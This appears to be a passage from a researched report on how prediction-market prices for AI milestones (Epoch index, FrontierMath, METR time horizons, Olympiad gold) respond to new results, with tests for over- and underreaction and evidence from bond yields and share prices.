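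Other modeling choices affect the forecasts less. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the two trend forecasts are 0.33 and 0.57. The formula also allows the walk to pass 165 and fall back before the deadline, but a record can't fall. Counting every path that reaches 165 raises the forecasts to 0.46 and 0.71. Real records also advance in jumps rather than daily steps. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks. A trader in late April could therefore expect only two or three more records before August, and a delay to one would have mattered a great deal.

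The scores also change between editions of the index. The example uses a later edition, in which Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported the lower score soon after the release, and ProPakistani gave 160 when Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June. Using 159 in the formula gives a probability of only 0.22, although the March record may also have been lower in that earlier edition. With the September scores, the probability is 0.49 before the release and 0.69 after it.

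A contract on the Epoch Capabilities Index needs a rule about revisions. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the most recent official scores at the end of the year. Under this rule, a recalculation of old results can justify a price move even if no company has released a new model.

### Why one outcome does not settle the matter

The contract would have paid nothing. In Epoch AI's September edition, the highest-scoring model released by 7 August was Claude Fable 5, at 162.5.

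The miss counts against the trader who said 0.95. A miss has a 38% chance if the trend forecast of 0.62 is correct, about eight times the 5% chance if 0.95 is correct. But the best score had reached 173 by late November, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page of model scores. A contract with that deadline would have paid, and the higher forecast would have done better. On the August contract, a forecast of 0.05 picked at random would have beaten both traders' forecasts.

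The size of the later gain doesn't clearly favor either method. Starting from 161.3 in April, the score would reach 170 by late November at 15 points a year, or 176 at 25 points a year. The actual score was about halfway between the two. A fair comparison requires many contracts, preferably on different benchmarks, because every contract on one index depends on the same few releases.

### Why a price should fall when nothing happens

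A contract that pays $1 if an event happens by a certain date loses value as the date approaches and the event hasn't happened. Suppose the event has the same chance of happening in every month, and the contract costs 40 cents with twelve months left. The monthly chance is then about 4.2%, because 0.958¹² is about 0.60. If the event hasn't happened after six months, the chance that it happens in the remaining six is 1 − √0.60, or about 23%. With three months left the chance is 12%, and with one month left it is 4%.

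In general, a price *p* should become

1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

when a fraction *f* of the original time remains and nothing has happened. The fall is consistent with the earlier rule that correct prices don't move in a predictable direction. In the first month there is a 4.2% chance of a jump to a dollar and a 95.8% chance of a decline to about 37 cents, and the average is still 40.

The price can therefore stay flat even when traders' opinions change a lot. If the contract still costs 40 cents after six quiet months, traders have roughly doubled their estimate of the monthly chance, from 4.2% to 8.2%.

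The chance is rarely constant in practice. Fan and colleagues, who use this formula to fill the gaps between deadlines, also give prices for contracts on an American strike on Iran. On 21 February 2026, a contract on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, one by 31 March 63 cents, and one by 31 December 75 cents. If the chance had been constant until the end of December, the two earlier contracts would have cost about 3 and 15 cents. Traders thought that a strike, if it came, would probably come soon, and it came on 28 February. If there had been no strike by the end of March, the December contract should have fallen from 75 to 32 cents, based on the 21 February prices.

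AI milestones are also more likely at some times than others, since records are usually broken when a company releases a major model. The price should decline slowly while no release is due, then drop sharply if an expected model appears and misses the threshold. In the Epoch index example, a constant daily chance would have lowered the probability from 0.39 to 0.29 over 49 days without a record. The trend forecast lowered it to 0.10, because a stalled record must rise faster to reach the threshold in the time left.

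### A test for too much movement

Someone who doesn't trust any model of progress can still check whether prices move too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare the movement of beliefs with the uncertainty they resolve. To measure movement, take every change in the price, square it and add up the squares until the contract settles. If a contract starts at *p* and its prices are always correct probabilities, the total should on average equal

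*p*(1 − *p*).

The proof takes one line of algebra. Write *p* for today's price and *q* for the next one, and measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50 cents and zero once the outcome is known. Then

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

If beliefs are correct, *q* equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The average squared movement therefore equals the average loss of uncertainty. Over the whole life of a contract, uncertainty falls from *p*(1 − *p*) to zero.

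Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if both land heads, so it starts at 25 cents. If the first coin lands tails, the price drops to zero and the squared movement is 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, the price rises to 50 cents and then goes to either a dollar or zero, for a total squared movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

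The Epoch index contract shows why one contract is a poor test. If traders had followed the trend forecast, the price would have gone from 0.39 to 0.62 and then to zero. The squared changes are about 0.05 and 0.38, for a total of 0.44. This is 84% more than the expected 0.24, even though the prices matched the random-walk forecast exactly at each date. If the record had reached 165, the total would have been about 0.20. A price that rises and then falls to zero has a large total, and only an average over many contracts can show whether such paths are too common.

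A single contract can fail the test only if its price swings wildly. For a contract that starts at 50 cents, the expected sum of squared price changes is 0.25. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin prove that correct beliefs produce a sum above about 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and they believe the true limit is nearer 1.31. Eight swings of 40 cents produce a sum of 1.28, which is below both figures. A single contract can't fail for moving too little, because a correct price may move toward the outcome in tiny steps.

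They therefore recommend averaging over many independent price paths, with a combined movement of at least 3. That takes about 12 contracts that start at 50 cents, or 33 that start at 10 cents. Five contracts on the same model release shouldn't count as five independent paths, so it is hard to collect enough technology contracts.

Trading noise can distort the result. If successive trades alternate between a bid of 47.5 cents and an ask of 52.5, each change adds 0.0025 to the measured movement. A hundred of them add 0.25, as much as the contract's expected movement, even if no trader's opinion changes. Using midpoints recorded once a day reduces the problem. The test also misses some errors because it detects only a tendency to drift toward or away from 50 cents. For example, prices that always jumped from 50 to 75 cents and stopped there would pass the test despite being wrong.

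The test has given mixed results on other subjects. Augenblick and Rabin found that the probabilities more than 3,000 people gave for nearly 300 geopolitical events moved 20% more than correct beliefs would. Prices for sports contracts on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount, after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. These errors can offset each other in an average, so a price with both could pass the test.

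The same arithmetic gives a rough size for a normal move over a shorter period. Xi and colleagues assume that the expected squared move over the next Δ days is *p*(1 − *p*)Δ/τ, where τ is the number of days left. For a 39-cent contract with 155 days left, a typical move over 49 days is about 27 cents. A rise to 62 cents would therefore be ordinary, but a rise to 95 cents would be about twice the typical move.

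Xi and colleagues tested the idea with about 6.8 million forecasts of hourly price moves on Kalshi. This term alone predicted the size of moves better than a standard financial model based on past volatility, and adding spreads and trading volume improved the predictions further. Prices on economic contracts followed the smooth pattern fairly closely, while sports prices jumped around events. Prices for AI milestones probably also jump around events, so a long flat stretch followed by a large move on release day isn't evidence of a mistake.

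### What steady drift suggests

If traders underreact to a result, the price tends to keep moving in the same direction afterward. Suppose GPT-5.5 Pro's score justified a price of 62 cents, but the price rose only to 50. It should then rise another 12 cents on average, as slower traders catch up or further results appear. If a price keeps moving in one direction after news, that is therefore a reason to suspect underreaction.

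Correct prices can drift too. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. If the chance of a gaffe is one half in each of three weeks, his probability of winning starts at 12.5% and doubles with each week that passes without one, to 25%, 50% and finally 100%. On a chart, this path looks like a market that reacted too slowly. In the other seven out of eight cases, a gaffe sends the probability to zero. A contract on whether the leader of an AI ranking will keep its place until the end of the month can climb in the same way. A contract on whether a milestone will be reached by a given date falls week after week if nothing happens.

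Choosing contracts after the outcome is known creates drift, however well traders judged the evidence. Every contract that once cost 40 cents and later paid a dollar rose by 60 cents, so a study of prices before famous AI milestones would find an upward drift for this reason alone. Interest also causes upward drift, but less of it. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in a year is worth about 95 cents today, and its price rises to a dollar without any news.

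Measuring drift against a trend forecast avoids some of these problems, but an error in the forecast then looks the same as an error in the price. Angelini and De Angelis note that studies of financial markets face this difficulty whenever researchers can't observe the correct value. A stronger test would use contracts and dated announcements chosen without regard to how the contracts settled, and would average the price moves after good news and after bad news separately. If prices kept rising after good news and falling after bad news, by more than interest and the passage of time can explain, underreaction would be the most likely cause.

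## Do prices follow the trend or the latest result?

Prices have followed the latest result on some benchmarks and the trend on others. After a striking result in mathematics in December 2024, prices rose a lot, then fell back when progress slowed. In contracts on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, prices stayed close to what an older rate of progress implied until a new model far exceeded it.

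There appears to be no systematic study of how the prices of benchmark contracts respond to new results. The evidence consists of prices in dated copies of market pages, which are often weeks or months apart, so it can't show how quickly a price moved. Most of these markets also had fewer than 200 traders.

### FrontierMath before and after o3

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. When it appeared in November 2024, the best AI models solved fewer than 2% of them. Manifold's market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 31% on 30 November and 29% on 16 December.

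Four days later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%. Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* used that score as its threshold. By 11 April 2025, the price of the 85% contract had risen to 55%, according to Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*.

A rise from 29% to 55% triples the odds, so if no other news mattered, traders gave o3's score a likelihood ratio of about three. That seems reasonable for a jump in the score from 2% to 25%.

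By 17 September 2025, the price on Manifold had fallen to 33%. If the chance of reaching the milestone in any given month is constant, having less time left explains about 10 cents of the fall. The other 12 cents suggest that traders had come to expect slower progress. They had some grounds for this, since Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported a best single-run score of 29%, barely above o3's announced score.

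The price hardly moved for the next seven months. It was 34% on 24 November, according to Manifold, and 35% on 19 April 2026. Without any news, it would have fallen from 33% in September to about 20% by mid-April, so traders had become more optimistic. The best score rose to 40.7% by the end of 2025 and about 50% in the spring.

A trend forecast for this contract depends almost entirely on whether it includes o3's jump. Because percentages can't keep rising in a straight line, it makes more sense to extend the trend in the odds of solving a problem. Between o3 and the end of 2025, the best score rose from 25.2% to 40.7%, which doubled the odds from about 0.34 to 0.69. Another doubling in 2026 would give a score of 58%, far below the threshold. If the trend instead starts at 2% in November 2024, the odds grew more than thirtyfold in about 14 months, and the same pace would put the score above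 90% by the end of 2026. A price of 34% is a plausible compromise between these two forecasts.

A smaller contract is a clearer case of traders expecting too much after o3. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* divided the year-end score into ranges. When it closed on 12 February 2025, traders gave a 59% chance to scores of 50% or more, including a 38% chance to scores of 65% or more. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, in a range they had given a 12% chance. However, only 14 people took part, and the contract opened after o3, so there is no earlier price for comparison.

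In early 2026, automated accounts bought No on Manifold's 85% contract and posted their reasons in the comments. One comment put the record at about 40%, but a later one went back to an out-of-date figure of 29%. Several claimed that Epoch AI had found a "fundamental wall" for current AI designs at around 70%. Epoch AI had only estimated that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of the models of the day, which together had solved 57% at least once. Newer models would probably do better.

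### Errors in the benchmark

Polymarket lists a stricter contract, which pays if a model scores at least 90% before 2027. Orrery's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* recorded a price of 17 cents on 25 April 2026, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The price had fallen 4.5 cents in a week.

The passing of a week explains only about half a cent of that fall. Traders may have expected more from the new model, which would explain the rest. According to Polymarket, variants of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored around 50%, with a recent high near 52%. A release that barely changes the record should lower the price of a contract that requires 90%, even though GPT-5.5 Pro set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But only about $51 was traded in the day before Orrery recorded the price, and Struct counted only 189 traders in total, so the fall may mean very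 little.

On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that about a third of the problems had fatal errors, and it stopped publishing scores while people reviewed the problems. Polymarket's summary of the contract gave this as a reason for less optimism. The price was then 22.5 cents.

The opposite conclusion was at least as plausible, because a faulty answer key marks correct solutions as wrong. If models scored zero on the flawed third of the problems, a model that scored 52% overall had solved about 78% of the sound ones.

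The corrected version supports this reading. Digital Applied (2026) reported in June that Epoch AI had fixed 135 problems and removed twelve. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed much the same. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each reached about 87% on the easier levels, Tiers 1 to 3, although that figure comes from a secondary leaderboard.

In mid-May, on Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?*, a score of at least 60% on those tiers traded at 66 cents, and at least 70% traded at 25 cents. These prices reflected both expected ability and traders' guesses about whether Epoch AI would publish corrected scores before the deadline. Even so, 25 cents looks low for a level that an existing model had probably passed.

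Because of the errors, the 85% contract on Manifold also came to depend on whether corrections counted. Its creator had decided that only the original benchmark would count. Traders in the comments thought that 5% or 10% of the problems were faulty. If the share was nearer a third, no model could pass 85% with the old answers, but two models were above 85% on the corrected problems by June. The apparent limit near 70% may also have come partly from the answer key, since a perfect model would have scored about 67% if a third of the problems were flawed and it got no credit for them.

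### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is roughly the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. The measure has no upper limit and the series goes back to models from 2019, so it gives trend forecasts a better basis than FrontierMath does.

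The Manifold market *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* covered the longest horizon among models released by the end of that month. When Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, traders gave a 57% chance to a result between six and eight hours, 25% to one between four and six, and 13% to one between eight and sixteen. One trader called six to eight hours "the obvious bet to make based on current trends."

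METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, a figure it published on 20 February, according to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*. By 8 March, the Manifold price for eight to sixteen hours was 92%.

Whether current trends pointed to six to eight hours depends on the date from which the trend is measured. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, puts the growth rate at a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, a time horizon of five hours in November 2025 would grow to almost seven by the end of February. But a user commenting on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon* calculated from METR's data that the horizon had doubled every 88.6 days since 2024, which would give about ten hours.

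To turn these estimates into probabilities, suppose that results typically miss the trend by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A result of eight to sixteen hours then has a chance of about 32% under the older trend and 59% under the newer one. If the typical miss is only a factor of 1.2, the chances are 17% and 90%. The traders' 13% was thus close to what they would have got by extending the older trend with great confidence.

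Prices for the end of 2026 also followed the older trend. On 1 February, traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 53% chance to a horizon over 20 hours and 45% to one over 21, so the median was just above 20. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, according to the METR employee's essay. The newer trend implied roughly four more doublings in 2026, which would have given about 80 hours, but traders gave only a 5% chance to anything over 50. On the doubling-time contract, one trader was willing to bet heavily against a doubling time under three months at a price of 7%.

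Traders had one good reason for caution: these contracts pay on METR's published figures, and longer horizons are harder to measure. According to one comment on the February contract, the upper end of METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 98 hours. A trader could expect AI to keep improving at the recent rate and still doubt that METR could show it. Still, the February result was well above what either the price or the older trend had implied. The METR employee, who had published forecasts only a month earlier, wrote that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative."

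Another contract, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, moved more with recent events. According to its table, reaching eight hours from GPT-5's horizon would require a doubling about every seven months, close to the older trend. Traders gave eight hours or more a 69% chance in September 2025, 57% in mid-December, and 89% on 7 February 2026, by which time METR had published its figure for Opus 4.5. The number of traders rose from 13 to 32 over this period, so some of the changes may reflect who had joined.

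Prices can also overreact to a new result. After METR published its figure for Opus 4.6, the February contract priced a horizon of sixteen hours or more at 25%, according to one of its traders. By 8 March the price was 7%. Part of that fall was justified, because only models released by 28 February counted, so the chance of another strong release had passed.

Traders continued to disagree about where the trend should start. On 25 March, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave a 79% chance that METR would report a three-hour horizon during 2026 at the stricter standard of 80% reliability. One trader noted that Anthropic's recent models had improved quickly on this measure, but that a trend line starting from o3 or GPT-5 came out slightly below three hours.

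### Contracts on one company's score

The price of a contract on one company's models depends as much on release dates as on the rate of progress. Several such contracts cover Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 PhD-level questions. In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *Google Gemini score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30?* priced a Gemini score of at least 50% at 66 cents, 55% at 27 cents and 60% at 6 cents. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Google had released in February, led the leaderboard with 46.4%, so Google needed to get a better model onto it within about six weeks to reach even 50%.

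About 11 June, the 55% contract was trading near 6 cents, according to Struct's *Will Google Gemini score at least 55% on Humanity's Last Exam?*. If the chance had been the same every day, the price would have been about 12 cents. The steeper fall is consistent with a contract that depends on a release. The last weeks add almost nothing to the chance, because they leave too little time for a company to launch a model and for the leaderboard to list its score.

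Contracts on other companies were also far from certain to pay out. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* listed the contract for that threshold at 4 cents on 8 June, and the one for 45% at 23 cents. A contract on OpenAI scoring at least 50% was priced at 38 cents on 18 May, up 4.5 cents in a day, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. The volume shown was only $94, so the move may have reflected one person's opinion.

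Some prices were inconsistent. On 6 June, Accrue showed a price of 25 cents for *Will Google Gemini score at least 50% on the FrontierMath Benchmark?* and 29 cents for the harder target, *Will Google Gemini score at least 60% on the FrontierMath Benchmark?* Buying Yes on 50% and No on 60% at those prices would have cost 96 cents and guaranteed at least a dollar, because at least one of the two contracts had to pay. The cost was probably higher at the prices sellers actually asked. Moves of a few cents in such contracts are not evidence of how traders respond to news.

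The same caution applies to a Polymarket contract on an Arena score of 1,550 by the end of 2026. Orrery recorded a price of 29 cents on 18 May, with no trading that day. The best score on 24 November was 1,539, so the target was 11 points away with five weeks left.

### What polls predicted

Forecasting polls offer a comparison with market prices. The website AI Digest asked 421 people what AI would achieve in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* set their median answers beside the results:

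| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repairs | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | use of a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters expected rapid progress and were mostly close, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations participants gave and concluded that many had based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was 7 points too high, partly because participants expected companies to train their models for the test.

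Extending past growth would not have produced an accurate forecast for every question. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from the survey's starting figure, which was several months old. Many participants also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling Epoch AI's later estimate of $6.4 billion gives only about $19 billion. Growth sped up, and revenue reached about 4.8 times that estimate.

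The survey is a good guide to what informed enthusiasts expected, but it gives only one median, so it is little use for studying how people revise their views. Half the participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected this later.

Metaculus' forecast on the same FrontierMath question did change. On 22 February 2025, the median of 15 forecasters was 65.7%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). The middle half of their forecasts ran from 52% to 78.5%, well above the actual result of 40.7%. A later Metaculus estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%. The February forecast was too high, as Manifold's price had been ten days earlier, so it is less likely that the small number of traders alone caused the error. The larger survey's median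 of 40% was much closer, but some participants may have answered before o3 or seen only the older score of 2%.

### Long records and single jumps

The contracts with the clearest prices around a new result are these:

| Contract | Price before | New result | Price after | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath over 85% before 2027 (Manifold) | 29% | o3 scores 25.2% | 55% after 16 weeks, 33% after 9 months | about 87% by June 2026, on corrected problems |
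| FrontierMath 50% or more in 2025 (Manifold) | not yet open | o3 scores 25.2% | 59% after 8 weeks | 40.7% |
| METR horizon of 8 to 16 hours by February 2026 (Manifold) | 13% | Opus 4.6 reaches 14.5 hours | 92% after 16 days | 14.5 hours |
| FrontierMath 90% or more before 2027 (Polymarket) | about 21.5% | GPT-5.5 scores about 50% | 17% after 2 days | about 87% by June 2026, on corrected problems |

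The METR contract is the best evidence that traders underreact to trends, because they gave little weight to the faster growth in horizons since 2024. The best evidence that they overreact to launches is the FrontierMath contract for 2025, where they took one very large jump as a sign that more would follow within the year. In each case, they gave about a one-in-eight chance to the range that turned out to be right.

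Both errors could come from how much history each benchmark had. METR's series was long enough for people to fit a trend, and an average over many years changes slowly when progress speeds up. FrontierMath was only weeks old when o3 appeared, so traders had almost nothing to compare with the latest score. If so, prices should overreact most on new benchmarks and underreact most on established ones.

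The evidence is too thin to establish this. Assuming the newer trend typically misses by a factor of 1.5, the METR result was 4.5 times as likely under that trend as under the traders' forecast. That is useful evidence, but it is a single outcome, and a well-chosen rival trend can look good in hindsight. The four contracts also depend on only three model releases, since two of the contracts depend on the same release.

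The 85% contract shows why the final score can also mislead. A trader who bought at 55 cents in April 2025 looked too optimistic for a year, then looked right once Epoch AI corrected the problems. The corrections don't show that this trader understood the pace of progress better than someone who sold at that price. A fair test would have to separate new results by AI models from changes in the scoring.

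### Bond yields and the date of AGI

US government bonds are heavily traded, although many things besides AI affect their prices. Economic theory suggests that news about AGI should affect them too. If people expect either enormous wealth or human extinction, they have less reason to save, so inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates should rise.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found the opposite in 2025 (summarized in Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Yields, the returns investors earn on bonds, fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, by a total of 1.5 percentage points on long-term government bonds. Around the same releases, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for the first general AI system earlier.

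Andrews and Farboodi used a model of asset prices to find beliefs that could explain such a fall. Investors may have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of either extreme outcome by 3 percentage points in total, or lowered their forecast of consumption growth by 0.6 to 3 points. Both are large changes for two years of releases. Either would also mean that AI news kept surprising investors in the same direction, which shouldn't continue for long if prices already include the expected rate of progress.

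Björkegren repeated the study with more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His sample has 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. For each release, he tracked yields from 15 trading days before the announcement to 15 days after it. The window starts early to account for leaks, since prediction-market prices for the week in which GPT-5 was released, for example, began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch.

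The median long-term yield fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open ones. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero, so the large total fall in the earlier study may have appeared because that study left out most open models.

The periods around the releases overlap heavily. Forty-seven periods of 31 trading days make 1,457 days, but fewer than 800 trading days passed between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Björkegren therefore also used a regression that models each day's change in yields as the general trend plus the separate effects of all nearby releases. The estimated effects were slightly larger. This method assumes that two launches in one week move yields by the sum of what each would have done alone.

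The results are hard to explain as a response to faster progress. Metaculus forecasts of the AGI date shifted similarly around open and closed releases, but yields moved in opposite directions. The change in yields also didn't depend noticeably on the model's Arena score, its distance from the best model, or whether forecasters had moved the AGI date earlier or later.

Björkegren suggests several other explanations. Investors may think that open models spread the gains from AI more widely, or that they lead more companies to borrow money for their own computers. Under the asset-price model, open releases would make extreme outcomes more likely and closed ones less likely. The timing could also be a coincidence, since the study assumes that release dates are unrelated to other causes of changes in yields. The difference between open and closed releases is better supported than the rise around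 open releases, which is hard to distinguish from the general trend in some tests.

Share prices respond to releases more as one would expect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranks companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use, based on records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models. Around releases by leading developers, the highest-ranked companies gained 1.7% more than the lowest-ranked over five days, or 0.9% more after adjustment for standard influences on returns. The response to other releases was weaker.

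From January 2024 to April 2026, the most exposed shares gained about 0.60% a week more than the least exposed. The difference was still 0.34% a week when Borri and colleagues removed the weeks of major releases. Investors may have been learning gradually about the effects of AI, or earning a higher return for holding riskier shares. Either way, the result concerns which companies will profit from AI, and a share price can rise on that expectation even if the likely date of a technical milestone stays the same.

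## How did traders judge AI at the Mathematical Olympiad and a claimed superconductor?

Shortly before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, traders on Manifold gave an AI a roughly 40% chance of reaching a gold-medal score. Within days of the contest, OpenAI reported that its AI had achieved one. In the summer of 2023, traders had given similar odds to LK-99, a claimed room-temperature superconductor that turned out not to be one. Thousands of people traded on each question, and many explained their bets in comments, so we can compare prices with the evidence traders had at the time.

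### A bet between two forecasters

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems, each worth up to 7 points. About the top 8% win gold. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), gold required five full solutions in seven of the previous ten years and four solutions in the other three years.

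Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI safety, argued in November 2021 about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8% for the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. A gold medal would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of two, because he had thought it twice as likely. If no AI won gold, the result would favor Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (0.92 divided by 0.84).

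Yudkowsky and Christiano didn't quite agree on what they were betting on. They had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest whose rules required developers to publish their AI as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by his estimate for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano had in mind an AI finished before the Olympiad in question.

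A reader of Christiano's post opened a Manifold contract that would pay if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged an AI's success. The early price was 58%, more than three times Yudkowsky's figure. One commenter bet it down to 40% and thought the bet was a bargain, but complained that the money would be tied up for years. A trader who put the chance at 12% could buy No at 60 cents for an expected gain of 47%, or about 10% a year until the end of 2025. Traders could hope to earn more on contracts that settled within weeks, so few had a reason to push the price down further.

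### DeepMind's silver medal and OpenAI's reasoning models

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry. They scored 28 points, one short of gold, but some solutions took up to three days.

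Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows a 20-point price rise beside a link to an early news article, since retracted, and a 30-point rise beside DeepMind's own announcement. The two rises may partly overlap.

Christiano read the result more cautiously. He had expected AI to solve geometry, certain kinds of algebra and the easiest problem of each day, but not hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In a 2025 comment on Manifold, he wrote that DeepMind's result matched these expectations well. He estimated that those skills were enough for gold in only 10% to 20% of years, when the problems happened to suit a machine.

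Traders were far more confident. After the silver-level result, a Manifold user opened a contract on the 2025 Olympiad alone, with clearer rules. The AI had to work within the students' time limits and without the internet, and reliable publications had to report the score by 20 August 2025. The price on *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was 65% when people had traded less than 9,000 mana (Ṁ), the site's play currency, and later reached 77%.

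OpenAI's reasoning models added to the optimism. When the company presented o1 in September 2024, a trader concluded that an AI might not need special training in mathematics, only more time to think about hard problems. The older contract also rose by 7 points around the time of a comment on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025. The comment gave no test result, but its writer asked who was testing the model on the 2024 problems and hoped for an answer within the week. By the spring, the price on Manifold was 82%.

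### The fall before the 2025 Olympiad

In March 2025, researchers tested leading general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which helps select the American team and also requires full proofs. The models scored below 5%.

Traders disagreed about how much this mattered. One pointed out that companies had trained these models mostly on problems with short answers, so the models had learned shortcuts that fail in a proof. Another bought Ṁ500 of Yes, arguing that AlphaProof avoids such mistakes because Lean rejects faulty steps. A third bought Yes because Google's Gemini 2.5 had scored about 25% soon afterwards. A skeptic replied that Gemini might have seen the solutions, since it was tested on 2 April and the contest had taken place on 19 and 20 March.

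The price of the contract on the 2025 Olympiad then fell for weeks. Volume can only grow, so it gives the order of the recorded prices even where their dates are uncertain:

| Total volume | Price | What traders had recently discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Ṁ110,000 | 69% | USAMO scores |
| Ṁ150,000 | 52% | real-money contracts at about 30% |
| Ṁ250,000 | 44% | a paper on AI in programming contests, and an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao |
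| Ṁ280,000 | 38% | whether the organizers would avoid problems that AI can solve |
| Ṁ290,000 | 43% | an offer to buy Ṁ10,000 of Yes at 40% |

Some of the reasons for selling were weak. A trader on Manifold bought Ṁ500 of No because Tao's remarks in a podcast seemed to imply that AI couldn't solve the problems in the time allowed. Someone speculated in reply that Tao had inside information. Another trader expected people to test their problems on AI models before proposing them and change any the models could solve. Others objected that the jury chooses problems to test students and has no reason to think about AI.

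A single order may have affected the last price in the table. A Manifold user had offered to buy Ṁ10,000 of Yes at 40%, so the price could not fall below that level until sellers had filled the order.

### Was the fall reasonable?

The older contract fell from 82% to 45%, and the one on the 2025 Olympiad fell from 77% to 38%. To justify either fall, the new evidence would have to be about five and a half times as likely if no AI was going to win gold as if one was. The USAMO scores alone were weaker evidence than that, because most traders expected that if any AI won gold, it would be a specialized system such as AlphaProof.

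Suppose traders gave AlphaProof a 70% chance and language models an independent 25% chance. The chance that at least one would succeed was then 1 − 0.30 × 0.75, or about 77%. If the USAMO scores had ruled out language models, the chance would have dropped only to 70%. The 70% and 25% are invented, but the result is close to the actual fall from 77% to 69%, which suggests that traders responded sensibly to the scores.

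The later fall to about 40% makes sense only if traders had also lost faith in AlphaProof. They had some reason to, because AlphaProof had needed days in 2024 and the 2025 contract allowed four and a half hours per session. Google had also published little about the system since 2024. Epoch AI was surprised that the company hadn't entered AlphaProof in other famous contests, and suggested that Google might have stopped investing in it or found progress too costly.

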